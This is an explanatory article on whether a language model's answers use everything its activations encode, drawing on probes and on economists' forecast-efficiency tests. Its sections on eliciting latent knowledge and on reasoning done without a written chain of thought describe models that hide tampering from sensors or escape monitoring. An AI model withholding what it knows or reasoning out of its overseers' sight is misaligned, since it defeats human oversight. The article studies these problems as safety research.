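# Testing whether a language model's answers use everything its internal states know

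## Model answers, internal states and probes

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it computes a long series of internal numbers, called activations, and uses the last of them to assign a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Since the early 2020s, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. Sometimes a probe is right when the model's own answer is wrong.

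In *Inside-Out* (2025), for example, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with publicly available weights, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same designation, and the model answered BMW. In 1,000 sampled answers it never produced "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes produced "Volvo", which also counts as correct. The researchers ran candidate answers through the model one at a time and scored each in several ways, three of which appear below.

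| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

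The probe ranks both correct answers highest. But it read activations that the model computed with "Volvo Buses" already in the input, so the example shows recognition of a correct answer and leaves open whether the activations that produced "BMW" also contained "Volvo Buses". The fairer comparison is with the fourth column, where the model also sees the candidate and only has to judge it. In that column, "Volvo Buses" ties for first place with "BMW Group". Much of what seemed to be missing from the model's answer therefore appears when the model is asked to judge a candidate instead.

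### From prompt to text

Gemma, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. The resulting vectors, one for each layer and token position, are called activations. A model of Gemma's size has about forty layers, and each vector has a few thousand entries.

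After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, YES with a logit of 2 and NO with a logit of 1. The difference between the logits, called the margin, is 1, and the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

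The logits show whether the model chose YES by a margin of 1 or 10, but the word YES alone does not. The full set of logits preserves nearly everything in the final vector because it has many more entries, but it lacks any information from earlier layers and positions that was not passed on. Whether an answer "leaves something out" therefore depends on whether the answer means the text, a confidence stated in words, a single probability, or all the logits. Each of these is an output view, and omissions are easier to find when the view is narrow.

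### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes one activation vector h, multiplies each entry by a weight, and adds up the products together with an offset b. It then converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset so that p is high on examples labeled "correct" and low on the others. The language model does not change.

Gekhman and colleagues built their training examples from about 2,000 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. When the model's greedy answer was right, they kept it as a positive example, then sampled answers to the same question until one was wrong and used that as the negative example. They wanted mostly questions whose answers the model had presumably learned, so that the probe would learn to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. They trained a probe for every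 layer and chose the best layer on about 200 further questions. After checking that the training examples did not reveal test facts, they scored that layer's probe on roughly 1,700 test questions.

A probe must be tested on questions it was not trained on. A linear rule with d weights and an offset can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points, unless the points line up in some special way. A probe that takes 3,000 numbers as input could therefore perfectly fit random labels on 3,000 examples, so its score on its training examples is almost no evidence that it has learned a pattern that holds generally.

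### Log loss, AUC and calibration

Probe training usually minimises log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome, measured in nats. A forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way.

AUC (the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones) depends only on how a score ranks the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. The bus example has two correct and four incorrect candidates, which form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating an answer ranks three of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.375, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's judgement of "True" ranks five pairs correctly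 and ties one, for an AUC of 0.69. The probe ranks all eight correctly, for an AUC of 1.

A probe can rank answers perfectly and still assign them mediocre probabilities. Averaged over the six candidates, the probe's log loss is 0.57 nats. Giving each candidate a probability of one third, based only on knowing that two of the six are correct, would yield 0.64. The probe does only slightly better because it gave the correct answer "Volvo" a probability of just 0.080. The "True" judgements do far worse, at 1.19, because the model was nearly certain that two wrong answers were correct. We can't draw conclusions about probes in general from six candidates for one illustrative question, but the example shows why the same probe's AUC and log loss can give such different impressions.

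Gekhman and colleagues use a measure similar to AUC. For each question, they pair correct answers with incorrect ones and compute the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, counting ties as failures. They then average this share over questions. An AUC that pools answers to many questions is easier to inflate, because a probe can score well by telling easy questions from hard ones, even if it cannot pick the right answer to a given question.

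Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 answers and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level; if only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. A calibrated model may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a third of the candidate answers are right, assigning one third to every candidate is perfectly calibrated but gives an AUC of 0.5.

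### The question in exact form

Calibrated answers can still leave information unused. For example, a model might give 100 answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.7, and get 70 right, which is perfect calibration. A probe of the model's activations might then sort the answers into two groups of 50, with 48 right in one and 22 in the other. Forecasts of 0.96 and 0.44 for the two groups would reduce the average log loss from 0.61 to 0.43 nats. If the split holds up on new questions, the activations could supply 0.18 nats of information per answer that the stated confidence omits.

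The general test compares the best forecast of the truth from the output view alone with a forecast that also uses the activations. If the second forecast has a lower log loss on fresh questions, the difference measures the incremental information in the activations. Economists test professional forecasters in much the same way, by checking whether their errors were predictable from information they had when they made the forecasts.

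The comparison has to be with the *best* forecast from the output, because a model may rank its answers well and still give the wrong one if its threshold for YES is too high. Anyone who sees the logits can correct that error without a probe. The definition also does not imply intent. An answer may omit information because the model was trained to withhold it, or because nothing in training connected that part of the computation to the output.

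### Eliciting latent knowledge

AI safety researchers' concern about this gap goes back to a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and his organisation, ARC, with identifying the problem, and says that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is still to ask it in some form.

LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* retells the standard example of a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the model to search for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may well represent the tampering internally, because it has to predict the footage correctly, but the footage doesn't reveal it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

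*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as latent if the person asking cannot observe it. That person therefore cannot directly reward a true answer about it. An honest model, which reports its own best estimate, can earn the same scores throughout training as a model that predicts what a human evaluator would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest model.

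Models that learn from text have a simpler version of the same difficulty, because their training rewards the likely continuation whether or not it is true. The LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* gives the extreme hypothetical case of a system that insists in Danish that it speaks no Danish. Collin Burns and colleagues, whose paper the post reviews, looked for truth in the activations without using labels. They relied on the requirement that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead used supervised learning, training a classifier on activations from statements they had labeled true or false.

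That title overstates what a classifier can show, and the word "lying" is only part of the problem. Gekhman and colleagues point out that success at judging single statements could come from a representation of uncertainty. A model's activations may reflect doubt about the answer "BMW" without encoding the correct answer, "Volvo Buses". They therefore compare many answers to the same question. Supervised probes also need labels, so researchers can train and check them only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. This limit bears more directly on the original problem, because Christiano, Cotra and Xu were worried about questions whose answers nobody knows.

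### Reasoning that leaves no text

For a time, developers had a partial substitute for reading activations. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer, and a person or a second model can check that text for signs of trouble. The method depends on models being unable to do difficult reasoning without writing it out.

Several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release. The abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without any written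 working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models in the test.

Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and an outside attempt to measure the same ability shows how rough such estimates are. The September 2026 post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 sets of tasks, again without written reasoning, to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That length was probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve properly. On the short-answer tasks, the raw estimate of 150 minutes fell to about 19 once the analysis added ten imaginary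 sets of very long tasks and assumed that the model would fail them all. There is still little doubt that Astra improved on GPT-5.5, since accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 63% to 100% on a test that requires chaining several look-ups together.

OpenAI's research suggests that the trend will continue. Pachocki et al. (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so a loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4. The first and largest stage of training is designed to lower it. Other things equal, better language models should therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

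A model that works through a problem silently may still report the result in full, and none of these studies compared answers with activations, so they do not show that such models' answers omit more. They do show that a growing share of the work happens where only a method that reads activations could check it. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on other models. Gekhman and colleagues used only three models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, to limit the computing required. Outside researchers cannot train a probe on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI does not publish its weights.

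## How economists test whether forecasts use all available information

Economists can rarely inspect the reasoning behind a forecast, so they check whether its errors were predictable from what the forecaster could have known. They have run such tests since the 1960s on share prices and on forecasts of growth and inflation. Researchers have recently applied several of these tests to language models.

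### Three sets of information

Much of the vocabulary comes from finance. In *Efficient Capital Markets*, a review of research on share prices, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" all available information. Testing that definition requires first deciding which information counts, so Fama sorted the existing studies by the set of information they used.

| Form of the test | Information set | Typical question |
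|---|---|---|
| Weak | past prices | Do past returns predict future returns? |
| Semi-strong | all public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits | How quickly do prices adjust to the news? |
| Strong | private information as well | Do insiders or fund managers know something that prices do not reflect? |

The sets grow from top to bottom, so the level at which a market first fails shows what kind of information its prices do not reflect. In 1970 Fama found no important evidence against efficiency at the first two levels and only limited evidence at the third. But the sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1991), reported that newer studies had found that up to 40% of the variance of returns over two to ten years was predictable, and had confirmed that company insiders have information that prices do not fully reflect.

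The sequel also calls the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it cost money. Fama kept it as a benchmark for measuring departures. Perfect use of information can serve as the same kind of benchmark for language models, although no one would expect an answer to make perfect use of every number a model computes.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

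Share prices are awkward to test because they mix a forecast with a reward for bearing risk. A published forecast of next year's investment is simpler. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If the forecasts need no correction, a is 0 and b is 1, and the standard test checks both at once. A forecaster who is always 2 points too low has a = 2 and b = 1. One who goes too high in good years and too low in bad ones has b below 1.

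Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this test to business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. One set of forecasts of spending on plant and equipment averaged $32.0 billion, close to the actual average of $32.6 billion, but the fitted line had a = 13.3 and b = 0.605. Correcting the forecasts with this line would lower a forecast of $40 billion to about $37.5 billion and raise one of $25 billion to about $28.4 billion, because the forecasters had overstated the swings in spending.

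The same regression splits the average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of the forecasts + residual variance

For plant and equipment, the first part made up 4% of the total, the second 44% and the residual 52%. A set of consumption forecasts was instead too low on average, at $287.6 billion against an actual $296.4 billion, and this bias alone accounted for 76% of the squared error. Most of the forecasts failed the joint test, and every slope was below 1, though usually between 0.91 and 0.97. These regressions had only 10 or 11 observations each, so they could reliably detect only large flaws.

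When the forecasts are probabilities and the outcomes are 0 or 1, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is a simple test of calibration. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. But a forecast can pass this test while ignoring a lot of useful information. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on every summer day and 40% on every winter day, and those are the true frequencies. The regression then has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. But the forecaster has a barometer and never looks at it. On the half of days with low pressure, rain is 10 percentage points more frequent than forecast, and on the other days it is 10 points less frequent.

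To detect this, the regression needs another variable, z, which the forecaster could have known at the time:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × z + error

If the forecast already uses everything relevant in z, then c is 0. In the rain example, let z be 1 on low-pressure days and −1 on the others. The regression gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.1. The values of a and b show that the forecast is well calibrated, and the nonzero c shows that it omits information in z. Mincer and Zarnowitz called a forecast "efficient" if b = 1, which is a much narrower property than using all available information.

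The size of c matters as well as its statistical significance. With 10,000 days of data, the test would overwhelmingly reject c = 0, which shows that the forecaster left out some information from the barometer. But adding the barometer would lower the average squared error only from 0.20 to 0.19, so the omission is small.

A nonzero c can also come from searching old data until some variable fits. Croushore (2025), in *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, examined earlier findings that growth forecasts make poor use of information about monetary policy. Using only the data available at each date, Croushore found it difficult to improve the forecasts by correcting this apparent inefficiency. Testing on new cases guards against this problem, as it does with probes.

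### Revisions that should be unpredictable

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, developed a test that does not need the outcome at all. It follows successive forecasts of a single event, such as January's and April's forecasts of growth for the whole year. Call the outcome Y and the information available at the two dates I₁ and I₂. If each forecast is the average outcome to expect given the information at that date, then

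F₁ = E[Y | I₁] and F₂ = E[Y | I₂].

Here E[Y | I₁] means the expected value of Y given I₁. Since April's information includes January's, the value of F₂ expected in January must be F₁. A forecaster who expected the forecast to rise by April should have raised it in January. Forecasts that meet this condition form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. The forecaster already knows the past revisions, so they should not predict later ones.

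Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. If a forecaster who raises a forecast from 2.0% to 2.3% in April usually raises it again by July, say to 2.5%, the April forecast didn't reflect all of April's news.

*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) had earlier found the same sluggishness in individual forecasting firms. It examined about 1,200 revisions between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to the consensus forecast. The pattern fitted forecasters who disliked large, sudden changes because such changes look inconsistent. If so, they may have taken in the news promptly but been slow to revise their published forecasts.

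Nordhaus called a test that uses only past forecasts a test of "weak" efficiency, just as Fama called tests on past prices weak, because each uses only part of the available information. Adding other variables can reveal inefficiency that the weak test misses. In *The Efficiency of Multivariate Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Deschamps and Ioannidis studied professional forecasts of GDP, inflation, unemployment and wages in the G7 countries. They found that a revision to one variable's forecast helped predict later revisions to the others, in the direction that standard economics would suggest.

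### Measuring one forecaster's information against another's

The extra variable z can be another forecast. If adding a second forecast does not improve on the first, economists say the first encompasses the second. Fair and Shiller (1988) compared forecasting firms and statistical models by regressing actual changes in the economy on several forecasts of those changes.

The best-known application concerns the US central bank. Its staff prepare forecasts before each policy meeting, and the bank keeps them secret for five years. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2000, used these records to find out whether the Federal Reserve (the Fed) knew things about inflation that commercial forecasters did not. They estimated

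inflation − commercial forecast = a + d × (Fed forecast − commercial forecast) + error

Moving the commercial forecast to the right-hand side gives

inflation = a + (1 − d) × commercial forecast + d × Fed forecast + error

so d is the weight that the Fed's forecast deserves. At d = 0 the secret forecast adds nothing. At d = 1 someone with both forecasts should discard the commercial one.

For forecasts beyond the current quarter, the estimates of d were mostly between 1 and 1.5. When the commercial forecast was 4% and the Fed's was 3%, for example, inflation averaged about 3% or slightly less. The result held when Romer and Romer left out the years from late 1979 to 1984, when inflation fell sharply and the Fed foresaw the fall better than commercial forecasters did. It also held when they used the Fed's forecast from the previous month, to remove any advantage from later data. When they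 included two or three commercial forecasts at once, the Fed's forecast had no value for the current quarter, but its weight was about 0.7 for the next quarter and near 1 after that.

Romer and Romer think the Fed's advantage more likely came from its staff's skill at interpreting data that others also had than from early access to data, which is a few days at most. "Private information" in this test therefore includes skill at interpretation. A probe raises the same ambiguity, because it learns from labeled answers and may contribute some skill of its own.

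Such an advantage may not last. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001 and found that the Fed was by then more accurate only about inflation, and only over very short horizons.

An encompassing test checks whether a forecast is efficient relative to a particular rival. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital, also defines efficiency in relative terms. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it makes no errors that you can systematically predict. It may still make large errors. A superintelligent system might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the system could use the same reasoning you did to correct the estimate.

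That last step assumes that the system can use any reasoning you can use and that it will apply the correction. Either assumption may be false for a language model. The phrase "relative to you" is the useful part of the definition, because any finding of efficiency or inefficiency depends on who or what is trying to predict the errors. A model's stated confidence might be efficient relative to a person who reads its answers but inefficient relative to a linear probe, and it might look efficient again relative to a worse probe.

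### How a well-informed forecaster can fail

All these tests assume that the forecaster wants to report an average or a true probability. Mincer and Zarnowitz measured accuracy by squared error, which makes the average outcome the best forecast. When errors are penalized in other ways, the best forecast can be something other than the average.

Suppose a shortage costs an electricity company three times as much per unit as spare capacity does. The cheapest forecast of demand is then the level that demand stays below three-quarters of the time. This forecast is too high on average, so the Mincer-Zarnowitz test will reject it even though the company has used everything it knows. The company also adds a larger safety margin on days when demand is harder to predict, so any measure of uncertainty will predict its errors, and the augmented test may reject the forecast too. *Evaluating the rationality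 of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) discusses how such unequal costs affect the link between Nordhaus's test and rational forecasting.

When a model answers YES or NO, unequal penalties for the two kinds of error change how probable YES must be before the model should choose it. If a wrong YES is penalized nine times as heavily as a wrong NO, the model minimizes its expected penalty by answering YES only when it gives YES a probability above 0.9. A forecaster who reports probabilities and is scored by log loss has no such reason to adjust them, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the probability they believe.

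Forecasters may also misreport on purpose. Those who sell forecasts care how they compare with rivals, and some may prefer to stay near the consensus. Romer and Romer considered this objection to their own result and argued that, in simple models of such behavior, the median forecast remains centered on what forecasters truly expect. It would also be odd for clients to keep paying for forecasts they knew how to correct.

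A forecast can change the outcome. If a central bank predicts high inflation and raises interest rates, inflation may be lower than predicted. The error is then predictable from the forecast, unless the forecaster allowed for the rate increase. Romer and Romer note that monetary policy has little effect on inflation for at least three or four quarters, so this problem should matter little for forecasts one or two quarters ahead.

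Fama called the general difficulty the joint-hypothesis problem. A test of market efficiency needs a model of what prices should be if investors use their information properly, so if the test fails, either the investors or the model may be at fault. The predictable long-run returns found by 1991 could reflect irrational swings in prices or reasonable changes in the return that investors require. Fama doubted that any test could separate the two precisely. Tests of forecasts have the same problem. A failure shows only that at least one of four assumptions is wrong: the forecaster used the information well, the test assumed the right losses from errors, the forecaster reported sincerely, and the forecast did not affect the outcome.

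Passing these tests can also be misleading. The 1991 review describes a model from Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers in which share prices drift far from their true value and may take years to return. Daily and weekly returns in that market are almost unpredictable, so the usual tests show little sign of the error.

### Tests of what language models say

The revision test is attractive for language models because it needs no answer key. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied it to models' written reasoning. A second model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, read the reasoning and gave each step a belief score between 0 and 1. The researchers then estimated

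change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error

and called β₁ the Martingale Score. It should be 0. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to beliefs which start low, a pattern they call entrenchment.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on forecasting events, judging contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. With ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and task had positive scores. The three exceptions all came from paper reviewing under a prompt that told the model to stick to its initial view.

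The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. At a score of 0.103, the gap between a belief that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.4 grows by about 0.04 with each step of reasoning. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall.

He and colleagues also found that forecasting setups with larger scores, positive or negative, tended to produce less accurate forecasts. They did not find this relationship for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. The score can also miss predictable revisions, because a martingale requires both β₀ and β₁ to be 0 and the score uses only β₁. A model that added 0.1 to every belief at each step would score 0, even though its revisions would be perfectly predictable.

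The more serious difficulty is measuring beliefs. Another model scores them by reading a text, and on small samples GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors in such scores distort the test. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.5, but the judge scores it as 0.6 at one step and 0.5 at the next. The belief then appears to start high and fall. If the first score is 0.4, it appears to start low and rise. Either way, the error creates a negative slope even though the belief didn't change.

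If the errors are independent from step to step with variance σ², a perfectly rational agent will have a measured slope of about

−σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

Akke and colleagues simulated such an agent, with noise matched to their real data. The usual calculation gave a slope of −0.035. They then corrected for the noise by using the previous reading of the belief in place of the current one as the predictor:

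corrected slope = Cov(change from t to t+1, reading at t−1) / Cov(reading at t, reading at t−1)

where Cov is the covariance. An error in the reading at t−1 has no connection with errors at t or t+1, so the bias disappears. The corrected slope was 0.002, with a 95% interval that included 0. The correction would not work if the judge made the same kind of mistake at every step, for example by always reading cautious language as doubt.

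Their main experiment had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemical and biological experiments in batches over ten rounds. The results came from existing data, so the researchers could run hundreds of campaigns. GPT-5-mini used the models' reasoning to estimate the probability each model assigned to each ingredient or setting being in the best combination.

Even after the correction, all five models overreacted to new results: their beliefs moved too much and then tended to move back. This was strongest in the first update, which was about three times as large as later ones. The overreaction went beyond emphatic wording, since beliefs inferred from the experiments the models chose agreed fairly well with their stated beliefs, with a correlation of 0.76.

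A second measure gave a similar result. For a rational agent, the average squared movement of beliefs equals the average fall in uncertainty. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has moved a lot without reducing uncertainty at all. This can happen once to a rational agent, but if it happens often, the movements were too large. All the models' beliefs moved more than the fall in their uncertainty justified.

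He and colleagues found entrenchment in models that reasoned about a question without fetching new evidence, while the models in the biochemical study received new data every round, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Independent noise can't explain the entrenchment, because it lowers the slope, and correcting for it would make positive scores larger.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, gave multiple-choice questions to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and computed the probability of each option directly from the logits, without using a judge. The model answered the same question repeatedly, with its own earlier answers in context each time. Since it receives no new information from outside, the average probability of each option should stay the same. In an example with Llama, it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

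The researchers tried putting "seed" answers, drawn from the model in the ordinary way, into the prompt before the repeated answering began. They also tried fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both methods reduced the drift, and combining them worked best. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the probabilities performed as follows.

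| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probability and accuracy. Using five seeds restored the accuracy lost through repeated answering and greatly improved log loss, but calibration error rose. Fine-tuning improved both log loss and calibration error but did not make the model more accurate than asking it once. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but does not guarantee good calibration. For example, a model that always assigns 0.9 to the same wrong answer satisfies the property.

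When outcomes are available, researchers can also run the older tests on forecast errors. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) put language models into a simulated stock market that is also used in experiments with people. In each single-model market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 rounds. The asset paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round and cash earned 5% interest, so the asset's fundamental value was 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout. Before seeing each round's price, the traders forecast it and the prices 2, 5 and 10 rounds ahead.

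The average error in forecasting the next price (price minus forecast) was 0.04 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, −0.31 for Grok-2 and −2.41 for GPT-3.5. For people in their own markets, it was 1.54. Most of the models had smaller average errors than people, but this doesn't show that they were better forecasters, because their task was easier. Prices in the GPT-4o and Claude markets stayed within about one unit of 14, while the average price in human markets typically strayed by about 20 units. The traders also helped set the prices they were forecasting.

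The more detailed tests ranked the models differently. Henning and colleagues checked whether each trader's errors averaged 0, whether one round's error predicted the next, and whether errors depended on the forecast. The last check is equivalent to testing whether the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope, b, equals 1. If error = β₀ + β₁ × forecast, then outcome = β₀ + (1 + β₁) × forecast, so b = 1 + β₁, which equals 1 when β₁ = 0.

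GPT-3.5 failed the first check at every horizon but did best on the second. This is possible because a constant bias ends up in the regression's intercept and leaves no pattern from one round to the next. GPT-4o had the smallest average error, yet most of its traders failed the third check, so an average error near 0 is weak evidence of efficient forecasting. Passing a check is also weak evidence, since each trader supplied at most 30 rounds of data.

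### Information that never reaches the output

None of these four studies used activations. They compared models' statements or probabilities with later ones or with outcomes. Such comparisons can fail to detect that a model's answers left out information it had, no matter how much they left out.

To see why, let J be the information that a forecaster actually uses and I the larger set that it has. If its forecast is E[Y | J], the correct average of Y given J, the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression gives a = 0 and b = 1. If J only grows over time, every revision is also unpredictable from earlier forecasts, by the same argument as before with J in place of I. Neither result depends on the information in I that is outside J. The forecaster who never looks at the barometer therefore passes both tests, even if the barometer predicts rain perfectly.

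A language model could be in the same position. The model in the earlier example, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.7, could keep repeating 0.7 however long it reasoned, and its stated confidences would form a martingale. Suppose z is 1 for answers in the more reliable of the probe's two groups and 0 for answers in the other. Its coefficient in the augmented regression would be 0.52, the difference between the groups' accuracies. Analyzing the stated confidences could not reveal this z, because they are all the same. It has to come from the activations, and each activation vector provides thousands of candidates.

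## Adapting the test to a language model

The language-model version of the augmented regression replaces the coefficient c with a trained predictor, which can handle so many variables at once. It then measures how much adding the activations reduces log loss on new questions.

### Setting up the test

The researcher first chooses a target T, which is either the true answer or whether the model's answer is correct. On YES/NO questions, the two targets are equivalent if the output view O includes the model's answer, because if YES is wrong, the truth is NO. If O contained only a confidence, such as 70%, a probe trained to predict the truth could improve on predictions made from O just by detecting whether the model was about to answer YES. On open questions, such as the one about the bus, the two targets differ because knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one.

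The researcher also has to fix O and choose the layers and token positions that supply the activations, H. The test then has four steps.

1. Collect questions with known answers, run the model, and record T, O and H for each. Divide the questions into a training set and a test set, keeping all answers to the same question together.
2. Train one predictor of T on O alone.
3. Train another predictor of the same kind on O and H together, using the same training questions.
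4. Compare the two predictors' average log loss on the test questions.

The null hypothesis is that T is independent of H given O, written T ⟂ H | O. If it is true, the activations don't help predict T among answers with the same output.

Suppose for now that both predictors are ideal and make the best possible use of their inputs. Let L(O) and L(O, H) be their average log losses. Then

L(O) − L(O, H) = I(T; H | O)

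The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between T and H given O, which is the standard measure in information theory of the information H provides about T beyond what O provides. It is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the null hypothesis is true.

The equation follows from the cost of a wrong forecast. If an event has probability p, forecasting q instead costs on average

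p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

extra nats. Let p be the ideal forecast from O and H together, and q the ideal forecast from O alone. The average of this cost over all questions is I(T; H | O). Squared error has a similar property, as Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) set out in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, a study of image classifiers. There the gain equals the average squared difference between the two ideal forecasts.

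### A calibrated answer that omits information

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 70% confidence in each answer, and gets 700 right. A probe of its activations sorts new questions of this kind into two equal groups, and the model gets 90% right in one group and 50% in the other. The table gives the log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

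| Forecast | Questions | Right | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 1,000 | 700 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for the first group | 500 | 450 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 for the second group | 500 | 250 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| Both groups together | 1,000 | 700 | 0.509 | 0.17 |

The model's confidence is perfectly calibrated but inefficient, because using the activations reduces log loss by 0.102 nats per answer. The formula for extra log loss gives the same average, since forecasting 0.7 adds 0.116 nats in the first group and 0.087 in the second. The Brier score falls by 0.04, which is the square of 0.2, the distance between 0.7 and each group's true rate. With 1,000 test questions, the standard error of the log-loss gain is about 0.013 nats, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

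Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this kind of shortfall grouping loss. It arises when answers with the same stated confidence have different chances of being right. They use a decomposition of the average loss into three parts:

average loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

If the model had said 90% every time and been right 70% of the time, its log loss would have been 0.765 nats. Of that, 0.154 is calibration loss, which disappears once a predictor trained on O learns that the model is right 70% of the time when it says "90%". Comparing the probe directly with the model's stated probabilities would credit the activations with 0.255 nats, when they contribute only 0.102. This is why the second step trains a predictor on the output instead of using those probabilities directly.

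Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that splitting the answers into groups gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. A finer split might separate the 50% group further, so the activations could contain more than 0.102 nats. The researchers also found grouping loss in pretrained image and text models, notably when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

### From the final state to the answer

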